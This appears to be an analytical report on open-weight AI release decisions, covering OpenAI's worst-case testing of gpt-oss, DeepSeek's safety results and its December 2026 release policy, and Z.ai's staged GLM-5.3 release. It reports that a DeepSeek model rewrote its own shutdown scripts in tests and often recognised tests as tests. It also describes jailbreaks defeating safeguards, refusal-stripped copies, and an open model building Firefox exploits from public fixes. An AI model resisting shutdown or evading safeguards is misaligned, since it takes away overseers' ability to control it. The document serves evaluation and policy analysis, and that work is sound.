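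### Who checked the test and who decided

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team. The draft contained early results for o4-mini, so the reviewers could suggest changes before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss.

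They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Several of these changed the tests themselves. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, gave the biology copy more practice at finding errors in procedures, and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. It turned down three urgent recommendations:

- Give the model a stronger supporting program in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.
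- Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that this would leave a major gap.
- Measure how far an open-weight model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in most of its tests, so the result would say little about real misuse.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. In its own account, published in October, METR (2025) was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent points. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for High. It had noticed that o3 already beat the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's result on that test seemed especially important for whether OpenAI would classify it as High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a "holistic" judgement. It later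 said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see how gpt-oss compared with experts and with o3, but not how far below High it was.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

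OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that gpt-oss was below High. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release the model. Neither the paper nor the model card names the person or group that gave the final approval. As with GPT-2, OpenAI chose who assessed the model, and this time it also did not disclose part of the standard the model had to meet.

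### Did the test reach the worst case?

OpenAI's conclusion depends on whether its team got as much out of gpt-oss as a capable attacker could. There are good reasons to think it came close. The team used the company's best training methods, which few attackers could match. In cybersecurity, it also tried several other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, letting the model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

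But the team tried only some of the possible methods. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple supporting programs, although other researchers had got better results by dividing an attack between several cooperating agents. They also did not train the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added knowledge their other training could not supply. According to the model card, the puzzle results are probably a lower bound.

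The test did not cover richer actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for honest reasons and publishes the resulting model. An attacker who could not have paid for that work could then build on the model.

The High threshold also concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, but most of the tests were harmless substitutes that measured the model's answers to questions. Their scores cannot show whether a novice could make anything in a laboratory, and even a middling score does not rule out that the model would give a novice useful help.

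OpenAI clearly described the attacker it had in mind, partly because METR had asked it to. Zhang finds that developers routinely leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret. The test is good evidence of what a well-funded group could do with 2025 methods, but weaker evidence about anyone with better methods or more resources.

Copies of gpt-oss will still be available as methods improve, and better agent software or cheaper training could push the same weights past OpenAI's High threshold. The best answer to this worry is that new tools will usually work on newer models too, and an attacker would rather start with one of those. Stronger open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, are already public. Better tools could therefore make gpt-oss more dangerous in absolute terms while its marginal risk continued to fall. A falling marginal risk clears OpenAI of much of the blame, but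 it does not reduce the total danger from open-weight models.

### Rival models as the baseline

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but it did not train dangerous copies of those models, and in most tests they had no web browser. Their worst-case capabilities were therefore probably higher than their scores suggest. The comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is a safer error than the reverse.

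However, gpt-oss clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, even without the extra training. The questions are not online, so this is one of the tests where a model is least likely to have seen the answers. The scores also leave out practical differences, such as how easily people can run or modify a model. A model that matches its rivals in ability can still add to the risk if it is much more convenient. From the tests as a group, it is reasonable to conclude, as OpenAI does, that gpt-oss added little, but not that it added nothing. Wallace and colleagues allow for a small addition in biology.

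In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise the more basic objection that OpenAI judged its model against a "moving target", using internal rules and without outside oversight. The target did move during the review. When SecureBio made its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The case for release became stronger within weeks because two other companies had published their models, although gpt-oss was no safer than before. If every developer judges its models against those already released, the least cautious developer sets the standard for all of them.

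One reply is that the baseline moves because the available models change. Once people can download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody from that ability. OpenAI could also point out that it did not rely on the comparison alone, since gpt-oss had to stay below High regardless of what rival models could do. Wallace and colleagues share Tse and colleagues' worry that small increases could add up, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

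This second reply is stronger, but it works only if OpenAI keeps its thresholds fixed, and outsiders cannot check that while the thresholds are secret. METR suggests that a developer could publish its thresholds and leave them unchanged from one model to the next, or at least show any new ones to outside reviewers before testing begins. Because gpt-oss met both standards, it is also unclear what OpenAI would have done if they had conflicted. If a model reached High when an equally dangerous one was already public, the company would have to choose between its red line and the argument that withholding the model no longer helps.

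### What has happened since

People soon removed the model's refusals, as OpenAI had expected. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of "abliterated" versions, which are copies altered to stop refusing. The worst-case test assumed that refusals would disappear, so their removal does not show that the review failed. The number of altered copies also does not show how many people have used them to cause harm.

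Wallace and colleagues hoped their method would guide other developers, but there is little sign that it has become standard. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Meta did not describe a worst-case test for Muse Glimmer either. Some developers may run such tests and keep the results private, but then the public has to trust their judgment that a release is safe.

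Wallace and colleagues also expected the test to become harder to pass. They wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. Developers would then need safeguards that survive further training, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

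## DeepSeek: from release without published tests to written conditions

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models, including an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had published R1's weights in January 2025 without any safety test results. Almost two years later, it set out in writing the conditions under which it would refuse to publish a model's weights.

### R1: weights in January, safety results in September

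R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that DeepSeek's reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of benchmarks, and that Chinese companies were clearly working at the frontier, especially in open models.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Companies could therefore run R1 on their own machines, and cloud providers could offer it without involving DeepSeek (Inc. Russia, 2026). Little is public about how DeepSeek reviewed R1 before release. In a general description of how its models work, DeepSeek mentions safety assessments and red-team tests but gives no results. It also says that the technology is neutral and that risks come from how people apply it. This view is common but awkward for an open developer, which cannot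 choose who applies its model.

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in a Nature paper in September 2025. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that R1 and the company's V3 model scored slightly above average on safety in a comparison with o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, DeepSeek judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls, such as the filters that a hosted service puts around a model. DeepSeek also tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Every model in the comparison then gave harmful answers notably more often, and open models were the most vulnerable.

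The result without outer filters is the relevant one for anyone who downloads R1. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing this unflattering finding, but it did so eight months after releasing the weights. The tests also measured how readily a model gives harmful answers, a kind of evidence that OpenAI's researchers had criticised a month earlier.

### Not tested, or not published?

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. The documents that came with it mentioned no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, though DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing them.

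There is some evidence that DeepSeek tested its models privately. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company had conducted internal evaluations. The newspaper added that American companies publish such findings but Chinese companies do not announce theirs. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, note that the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown, and link the secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks. The newspaper's report came out before V3.2, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek tested that model.

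DeepSeek was not unusual in this. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). Many of the other models may have been small or minor variants of earlier ones, so the share among each company's strongest models would be more informative.

It matters whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 privately or not at all, because a company can still hold back a model after a private test. If DeepSeek tested V3.2 and found little danger, releasing it may have been quite reasonable, and the only loss was that outsiders could not check the decision. If DeepSeek did not test the model, nobody knew how dangerous it was before release, and outsiders could begin to find out only when the copies could no longer be recalled.

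### V4 and its outside testers

More became known about V4, largely because outsiders tested it. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on attempts to get past the model's built-in safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that the safeguards were brittle.

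On 13 August DeepSeek replaced the preview with an official version, V4-Pro-0813, again under the MIT licence (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*). DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation of this version from Concordia AI, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment compared V4-Pro-0813 with the April preview, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

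| Area | Main reason for concern | Main limit on the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | V4 Pro can help users find and exploit software flaws | It cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beat human baselines on some tests and may make laboratory troubleshooting easier | It was less capable than the strongest models |
| Chemistry | It has substantial knowledge | It did not match the best models in reasoning or in knowledge of hazardous compounds |
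| Harmful manipulation | It avoids persuasion on harmful topics clearly less often than other models | It avoids it more often than the preview did, and its covert attempts are easier to spot |
| Loss of control | Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In all five areas, Concordia AI rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The jailbreak results were less reassuring, with safety scores falling by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but the downloadable model does not include them.

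The shutdown result attracted the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. In 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12% with them, V4 Pro rewrote the script that would have shut it down. Concordia AI found that the model frequently recognised tests of this kind as tests, and advises caution in reading the results. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle. The result does show that V4 Pro can interfere with its own shutdown when it has access to the script. That matters to a company that wants to run it as an agent, although an artificial test cannot show how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary work.

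Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. Nothing in the results suggests that this connection affected them, and the findings about shutdown scripts were unfavorable to DeepSeek. A more serious limit is that Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not train it further. Even without guardrails, V4 Pro still had the refusals DeepSeek had trained into it, so the tests may understate what the model could do if a misuser removed those refusals. The assessment was published 15 weeks after the official release, too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

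### Attacks that involved DeepSeek models

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike described attacks in 14 countries that involved DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF, says that attackers have used open models to write viruses and hacking tools, but it cites no specific cases.

Real attacks show that people are willing to misuse a model, which a benchmark cannot show. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the model's open release caused. To establish that, an investigator would need to know whether the attackers ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service, and whether another model would have served them as well. The number of countries shows how far the attacks spread, but it doesn't help answer either question.

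The marginal risk of V4 Pro may have been small in terms of ability, since stronger open-weight models were available by the autumn. But attackers may prefer a weaker model that is cheap, familiar or easy to jailbreak, and the jailbreak results suggest that V4 Pro's safeguards were fairly easy to bypass.

### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published the "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website. DeepSeek uses "systemic risks" to mean the large-scale harms that very capable general models might cause. The document is 12 pages long, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and opens by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights. DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research, helps the economy and lets outsiders inspect its models. Exame (2026) reports that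 DeepSeek also says the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions.

DeepSeek has two such channels. It runs models on its own servers for users of its website or API, and it publishes weights for download. The policy requires separate approval for each channel, so approval to offer a model through the API does not cover publishing its weights.

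The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological threats
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, including a model copying or improving itself without human direction

DeepSeek assigns a level to the model in each area separately. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models that people can use through an API. If *c* is the new model's capability in one area, *o* that of the strongest open-weight model and *f* that of the leading closed models, the levels are:

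- L1 if *c* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*
- L3 if *c* ≥ *f*

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed scores, so these formulas make the comparison look more exact than it is. The table shows what must happen at each level before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights.

| Level | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | Standard release procedures |
| L2 | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
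| L3 | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient margin of safety, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to a danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after protective measures. DeepSeek refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the categories of red line. According to Actualno, DeepSeek acknowledges that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still developing.

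Inc. Russia reports that if an L3 model does not have a sufficient margin, DeepSeek can delay it, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities. Customers might still be able to use the original through the API. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* that an L2 model needs the red-line analysis, protective measures and approval for any release, including one on DeepSeek's own servers. According to the site, the tests without filters and the possible staged release apply only to open weights.

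The tests without filters are the part of the policy most specific to open release. DeepSeek turns off the protections that surround the model on its servers and tests it in all four areas. Accounts differ on which models need these tests. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews report that the requirement covers every model DeepSeek considers for open release, while IT之家 mentions it only at L2. The broader reading makes more sense, because DeepSeek cannot be sure that a model belongs in L1 if filters blocked some of the answers during testing.

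According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the ethics committee has at least seven members, who may include outside experts. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This protects evaluators from pressure to meet a launch date, though both groups still work for the same company.

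DeepSeek also promises to state in the model card of each future release which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. The company weighs dangers against benefits, including that security teams can use a model on their own machines. Such a statement would be a clear improvement on the V3.2 release if it contains enough detail for a reader to disagree with it.

### An example: level with the frontier in cyberattacks only

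Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is good at breaking into computers but otherwise unremarkable. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous capability.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 60 | 70 | L2 |
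| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 65 | L1 |

DeepSeek assesses each area separately, so the new model's score in cyberattacks is enough to trigger the strictest conditions. A policy based on overall ability would place the model in L1 and let DeepSeek publish it with few further conditions, because its average score of 58 is below the strongest open-weight model's 61.

DeepSeek might approve the model for its API. Before deciding whether to release the weights, it would turn off its service filters, test the model and compare the results with its red line. Suppose the red line, which is also invented, is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. In the tests, the model finds flaws and writes working attacks, but it fails when it has to move from one machine to the next.

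The committee must then decide whether the model's tendency to get lost leaves a sufficient margin of safety. It should allow for what users will do after release, such as giving the model better tools, letting it try many times or training it further. If a few weeks of such work could take the model past the red line, the margin is too small, even though it failed every complete attack in the tests. If the committee is satisfied, DeepSeek records its reasons internally and can publish the weights.

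If the committee isn't satisfied, the choice is harder than the policy's list of options suggests. A delay gives defenders time to repair their systems but leaves the model unchanged. Weakening the model's hacking skills may also make it worse at programming, although Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly released models with reduced offensive skills. Keeping the weights closed and selling access through the API may then be the simplest solution.

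V4-Pro-0813 had a similar profile but did not reach the frontier. It had mixed results on general benchmarks but did well at finding security flaws, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. Concordia AI nevertheless placed its cyber capability below that of both the best open-weight model and the best closed one. By that comparison, it would have been L1 in cyberattacks and in the other areas.

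### How strict the policy is

V4 Pro's L1 result shows how much the policy depends on other companies' releases. Although the model resisted shutdown in tests and was vulnerable to jailbreaks, DeepSeek would not have needed a red-line analysis for it, because stronger open-weight models already existed. This reasoning is defensible as a judgement of marginal risk.

The standard can also weaken without DeepSeek doing anything. If a rival published weights that scored 85 in cyberattacks and set the new frontier, the imaginary model would drop from L3 to L1 but remain just as dangerous. OpenAI faced the same objection over gpt-oss, but its High threshold applied regardless of rival models. DeepSeek applies its red lines only from L2 upwards. If another company publishes a model that crosses one of them, DeepSeek's L1 rule does not protect against a slightly weaker model that crosses it too.

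Comparing models can also lead to stricter decisions. ChinaTechNews describes the closed reference as the leading models available through an API. When a company withholds an especially dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, that model doesn't count toward the reference, so DeepSeek reaches L3 sooner. Refusing dangerous questions may also make closed models seem less capable than they are, which would have the same effect.

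The test without filters may be too weak for the decisions that depend on it. ChinaTechNews says the test removes the external guardrails, and neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode mentions further training. If there is none, the model's own refusals would remain, so this would not be a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Refusals could also lower a model's measured capability and place it in L1 when it belongs in L2.

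Another weakness is that DeepSeek records the safety margin internally and does not commit to publishing its full analysis for L3 models, so outsiders may learn that a margin exists without learning how large it is. DeepSeek has good reasons to keep some details secret, since a precise account of a model's ability to attack networks might help attackers. But it could show the analysis to a few outside reviewers under confidentiality, as OpenAI did with parts of its work on gpt-oss.

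The policy also does not mention an outside veto. Experts from outside the company may sit on the ethics committee, but DeepSeek set the committee up, and the policy does not require a majority of outsiders or the consent of an independent body. Concordia AI had considerable freedom to report what it found, but no power over the release. Giving such an evaluator the model before publication, and publishing the evaluator's objections if DeepSeek went ahead anyway, would take the company some time but make the approval much easier to trust.

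By early December, DeepSeek had not withheld any model under the policy or announced that it would keep a particular one closed. It had published the policy only days before, so this is weak evidence of how strictly it will apply the rules. The stricter levels will apply only when DeepSeek builds a model that matches the best open-weight model in at least one of the four areas.

### Liang Wenfeng's promise to investors

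In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its strongest models. He also said he saw no advantage in closed models and asked what ByteDance had gained by keeping its model closed. AiF gives these remarks as they circulated in Russian, so the exact wording is uncertain. They fit DeepSeek's statement, in its general description of its models, that it publicly releases all their weights.

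The policy makes Liang's unconditional promise conditional, and the condition applies to exactly the models he had singled out. But AiF goes too far in calling the promise the direct opposite of the policy, because DeepSeek can still release its strongest model openly if the model stays below L3 or has a sufficient margin of safety. Neither statement binds the company for long, since Liang can change his mind and DeepSeek can revise the policy when it likes.

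Safety is a plausible reason for the change. In the five months between the two statements, an outside evaluator saw a DeepSeek model rewrite its shutdown scripts, and Chinese officials and rival developers became more cautious. DeepSeek may also have a commercial reason. Companies would depend more on its cloud service if it kept its best models closed, as Inc. Russia points out, although they could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. If DeepSeek one day withholds the weights of an L3 model and sells access through its API, customers will have to trust its claim that the margin of safety was too small.

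## GLM-5.3: weights published after a restricted test period

DeepSeek's policy lists staged release as something to consider for its stronger models. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, had tried it in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3, gave selected security specialists early access, and published the weights about two weeks later. It said it waited because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

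### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The previous model, GLM-5.2, had already raised concern. SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested it through the public API with tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the tasks.

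The absence of refusals is stronger evidence of weak safeguards in biology than in hacking, because security professionals attack test systems as part of their job, and even gpt-oss refused only in biology. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and got more mixed results. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which suggests that it blocked some. It also seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. SaferAI's finding of zero refusals therefore applies to its own set of tasks, and other questions might have drawn refusals.

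Someone testing a model through an API can examine it only as the developer serves it. The developer may run filters that the tester cannot see, or change the model the following week, and the tester cannot train the model further. Any filters on Z.ai's servers could only have added protection, so a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would be unlikely to refuse more often than the API version did. The capability scores are a minimum, because somebody with the weights could improve the model before using it.

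The security company Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself, avoiding any filters on Z.ai's servers. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, and solved three that required it to chain several steps and change approach when the first one failed.

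### Two weeks in August

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners would get access, under a tiered programme and in controlled environments. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* mentions a "trusted access" scheme for the model's sensitive functions.

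My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* lists Z.ai's coding products and API among the first places to use the model, which suggests that other customers hardly had to wait. Tse and colleagues describe a stricter order, with vetted partners first, then wider access and the API, and the weights last. Both accounts could be right if the partners started using the model before the announcement. Some outside teams evidently did, because Z.ai already had results from security teams in China to present on 14 August. The restricted period may therefore have lasted longer than two weeks, although none of these accounts gives a starting date.

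Z.ai published the weights before the end of August. The files on Hugging Face later reached about 410,000 downloads in a month, and the site lists 37 compressed versions of the model. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a closed alternative, but it also had direct experience of the risk, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

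OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months. Z.ai instead released a single GLM-5.3 model to progressively larger audiences, so the public had no weaker version of it to try first, although GLM-5.2 partly filled that role.

### The flaws the testers reported

Z.ai and the Chinese security teams ran its models on real open-source software. After experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and web applications. According to Axios, the affected projects include the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. VentureBeat says GLM-5.3 also reportedly found a serious flaw in the coding tool Cursor.

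The accounts disagree about how serious the flaws were. My Big Plunge reports 1,097 flaws of "medium-to-high" severity, while Axios reports more than 1,000 that Z.ai considered critical or high. The difference matters because a medium-severity flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Axios also attributes the total to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of the flaws.

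Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights. This is the most useful way for a developer to use a restricted period, because anyone who downloads the model can search the same software and may find the same flaws. At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had made 53 findings public and was keeping the other 2,383 or so under embargo while it notified the projects. Two weeks is a short time for a volunteer who maintains a small project to read the report, confirm the flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. There is no public count of how many fixes were ready when the weights came out.

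Outsiders could briefly have followed the repairs in a Security Disclosure Ledger, a public list that Z.ai opened on 14 August to show the flaws and whether it had disclosed them. In October, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that the list had disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now promises to publish future findings through Chinese state vulnerability databases. Colville connects the change to Beijing's rules on how companies and researchers disclose flaws.

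Z.ai may still be warning the affected projects, but the removal makes the claim of 2,436 flaws harder to check, and foreign maintainers now depend on a channel that the Chinese government controls. According to Colville, a developer in China can be open about security findings only as long as the government allows it.

### What Z.ai published about the model

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and gives its scores on three hacking tests, along with the test settings.

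| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws, % of 1,507 tasks | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | Developing exploits for real flaws, average score on 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. It improved most over GLM-5.2 at exploitation, which is the more dangerous skill because an attacker needs it to do damage. Z.ai adjusted the six hours in the last row for each model's speed, so they are not clock time.

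These scores are evidence of ability but provide little information about safety. The card contains no results from the partners' tests or from the safety evaluation that Z.ai gave as a reason for the delay. It also does not state what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. OpenAI also kept part of its standard for gpt-oss secret, but it published the tests and most of the reviewers' objections.

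Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to the model card, every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with Z.ai's skill and computing power could have used post-training to raise its ExploitBench score from 24 to 54. Few people who would misuse the model have those resources, though a state might. GLM-5.3 is therefore a fair indication of the worst case for GLM-5.2, but it arrived two months too late to inform the decision to publish GLM-5.2.

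It is unclear how deliberate the improvement was. The card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and attributes it to scaling up post-training, while Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both can be true if the practice worked better than Z.ai expected. The difference matters for safety review because a developer can leave out hacking practice but cannot easily avoid a skill that comes with good programming.

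Outside tests of the safeguards appeared only after the weights were public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

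A better score would not have protected the downloaded copies for long, but the result still helps in judging the delay. Z.ai had said that it would use the two weeks partly for what eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) called "security hardening". If simple techniques worked most of the time a month later, the hardening did little to stop even unskilled people from misusing the model.

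### Epoch's Firefox experiment

On 29 October, Epoch AI published the clearest evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do. Its researchers studied the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a fix for a flaw and users receiving it. Mozilla adds security fixes to the Firefox browser's public source code before it releases the next version, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. An attacker who can tell which changes are security fixes can work out the flaws and use them against anyone who has not yet received the new version.

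Turning a public security fix into a working exploit used to take skill and time, or access to a closed frontier model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises Epoch's test of whether a hacker with few resources could now leave the work to an open-weight model. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

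GLM-5.3 had simple tools and the information that was public on the day each version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full report, the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then gave it no more help. The model identified the relevant changes and decided which flaws to use.

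In Epoch's tests, it succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0 to 158.0.1). Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch accessed the model through hosting companies and Z.ai itself, and none of them blocked the work.

The experiment has several limits:

- Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole. Most of this went on preliminary tests and on building a realistic copy of the environment that was cut off from the internet. A real attacker could skip some of these costs but not all of them.
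- The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so the same attacks should now be harder.
- Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.
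- The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise. A criminal can of course do the same.

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Their experiment did not compare GLM-5.3 with other models, so it does not show how much risk GLM-5.3 adds. But it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the model attacked the version then in use of a browser with about 200 million users and carried out every step from finding the flaw to stealing the file.

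### Could the test period have caught this?

The partners could not have tested these six versions, because the first came out in September, but they could have run the same kind of test on the version of Firefox available in August. A single attempt fits easily into two weeks, although Epoch's preparations might have taken longer. The patch gap was a known weakness, and Z.ai's testers were already working on browser engines.

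The restricted test apparently focused on new flaws. The published results count those the model found, which is the right measure for a programme meant to help defenders. Epoch's attacks, however, began with flaws that Mozilla had already found and repaired. Reviewers who started from threat modelling would have asked how a criminal with a thousand dollars might use GLM-5.3, and old flaws with public repairs are an obvious answer. Z.ai may have asked this and kept the results private.

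Z.ai could have found the risk more easily than reduced it, since it could not close the patch gap on its own. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them into the stable version faster. A warning in August would have given Mozilla a reason to make these changes before the weights came out. Thousands of smaller projects would have needed the same warning and the staff to act on it. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but attackers can still use a model that needs only 12 hours to strike between updates.

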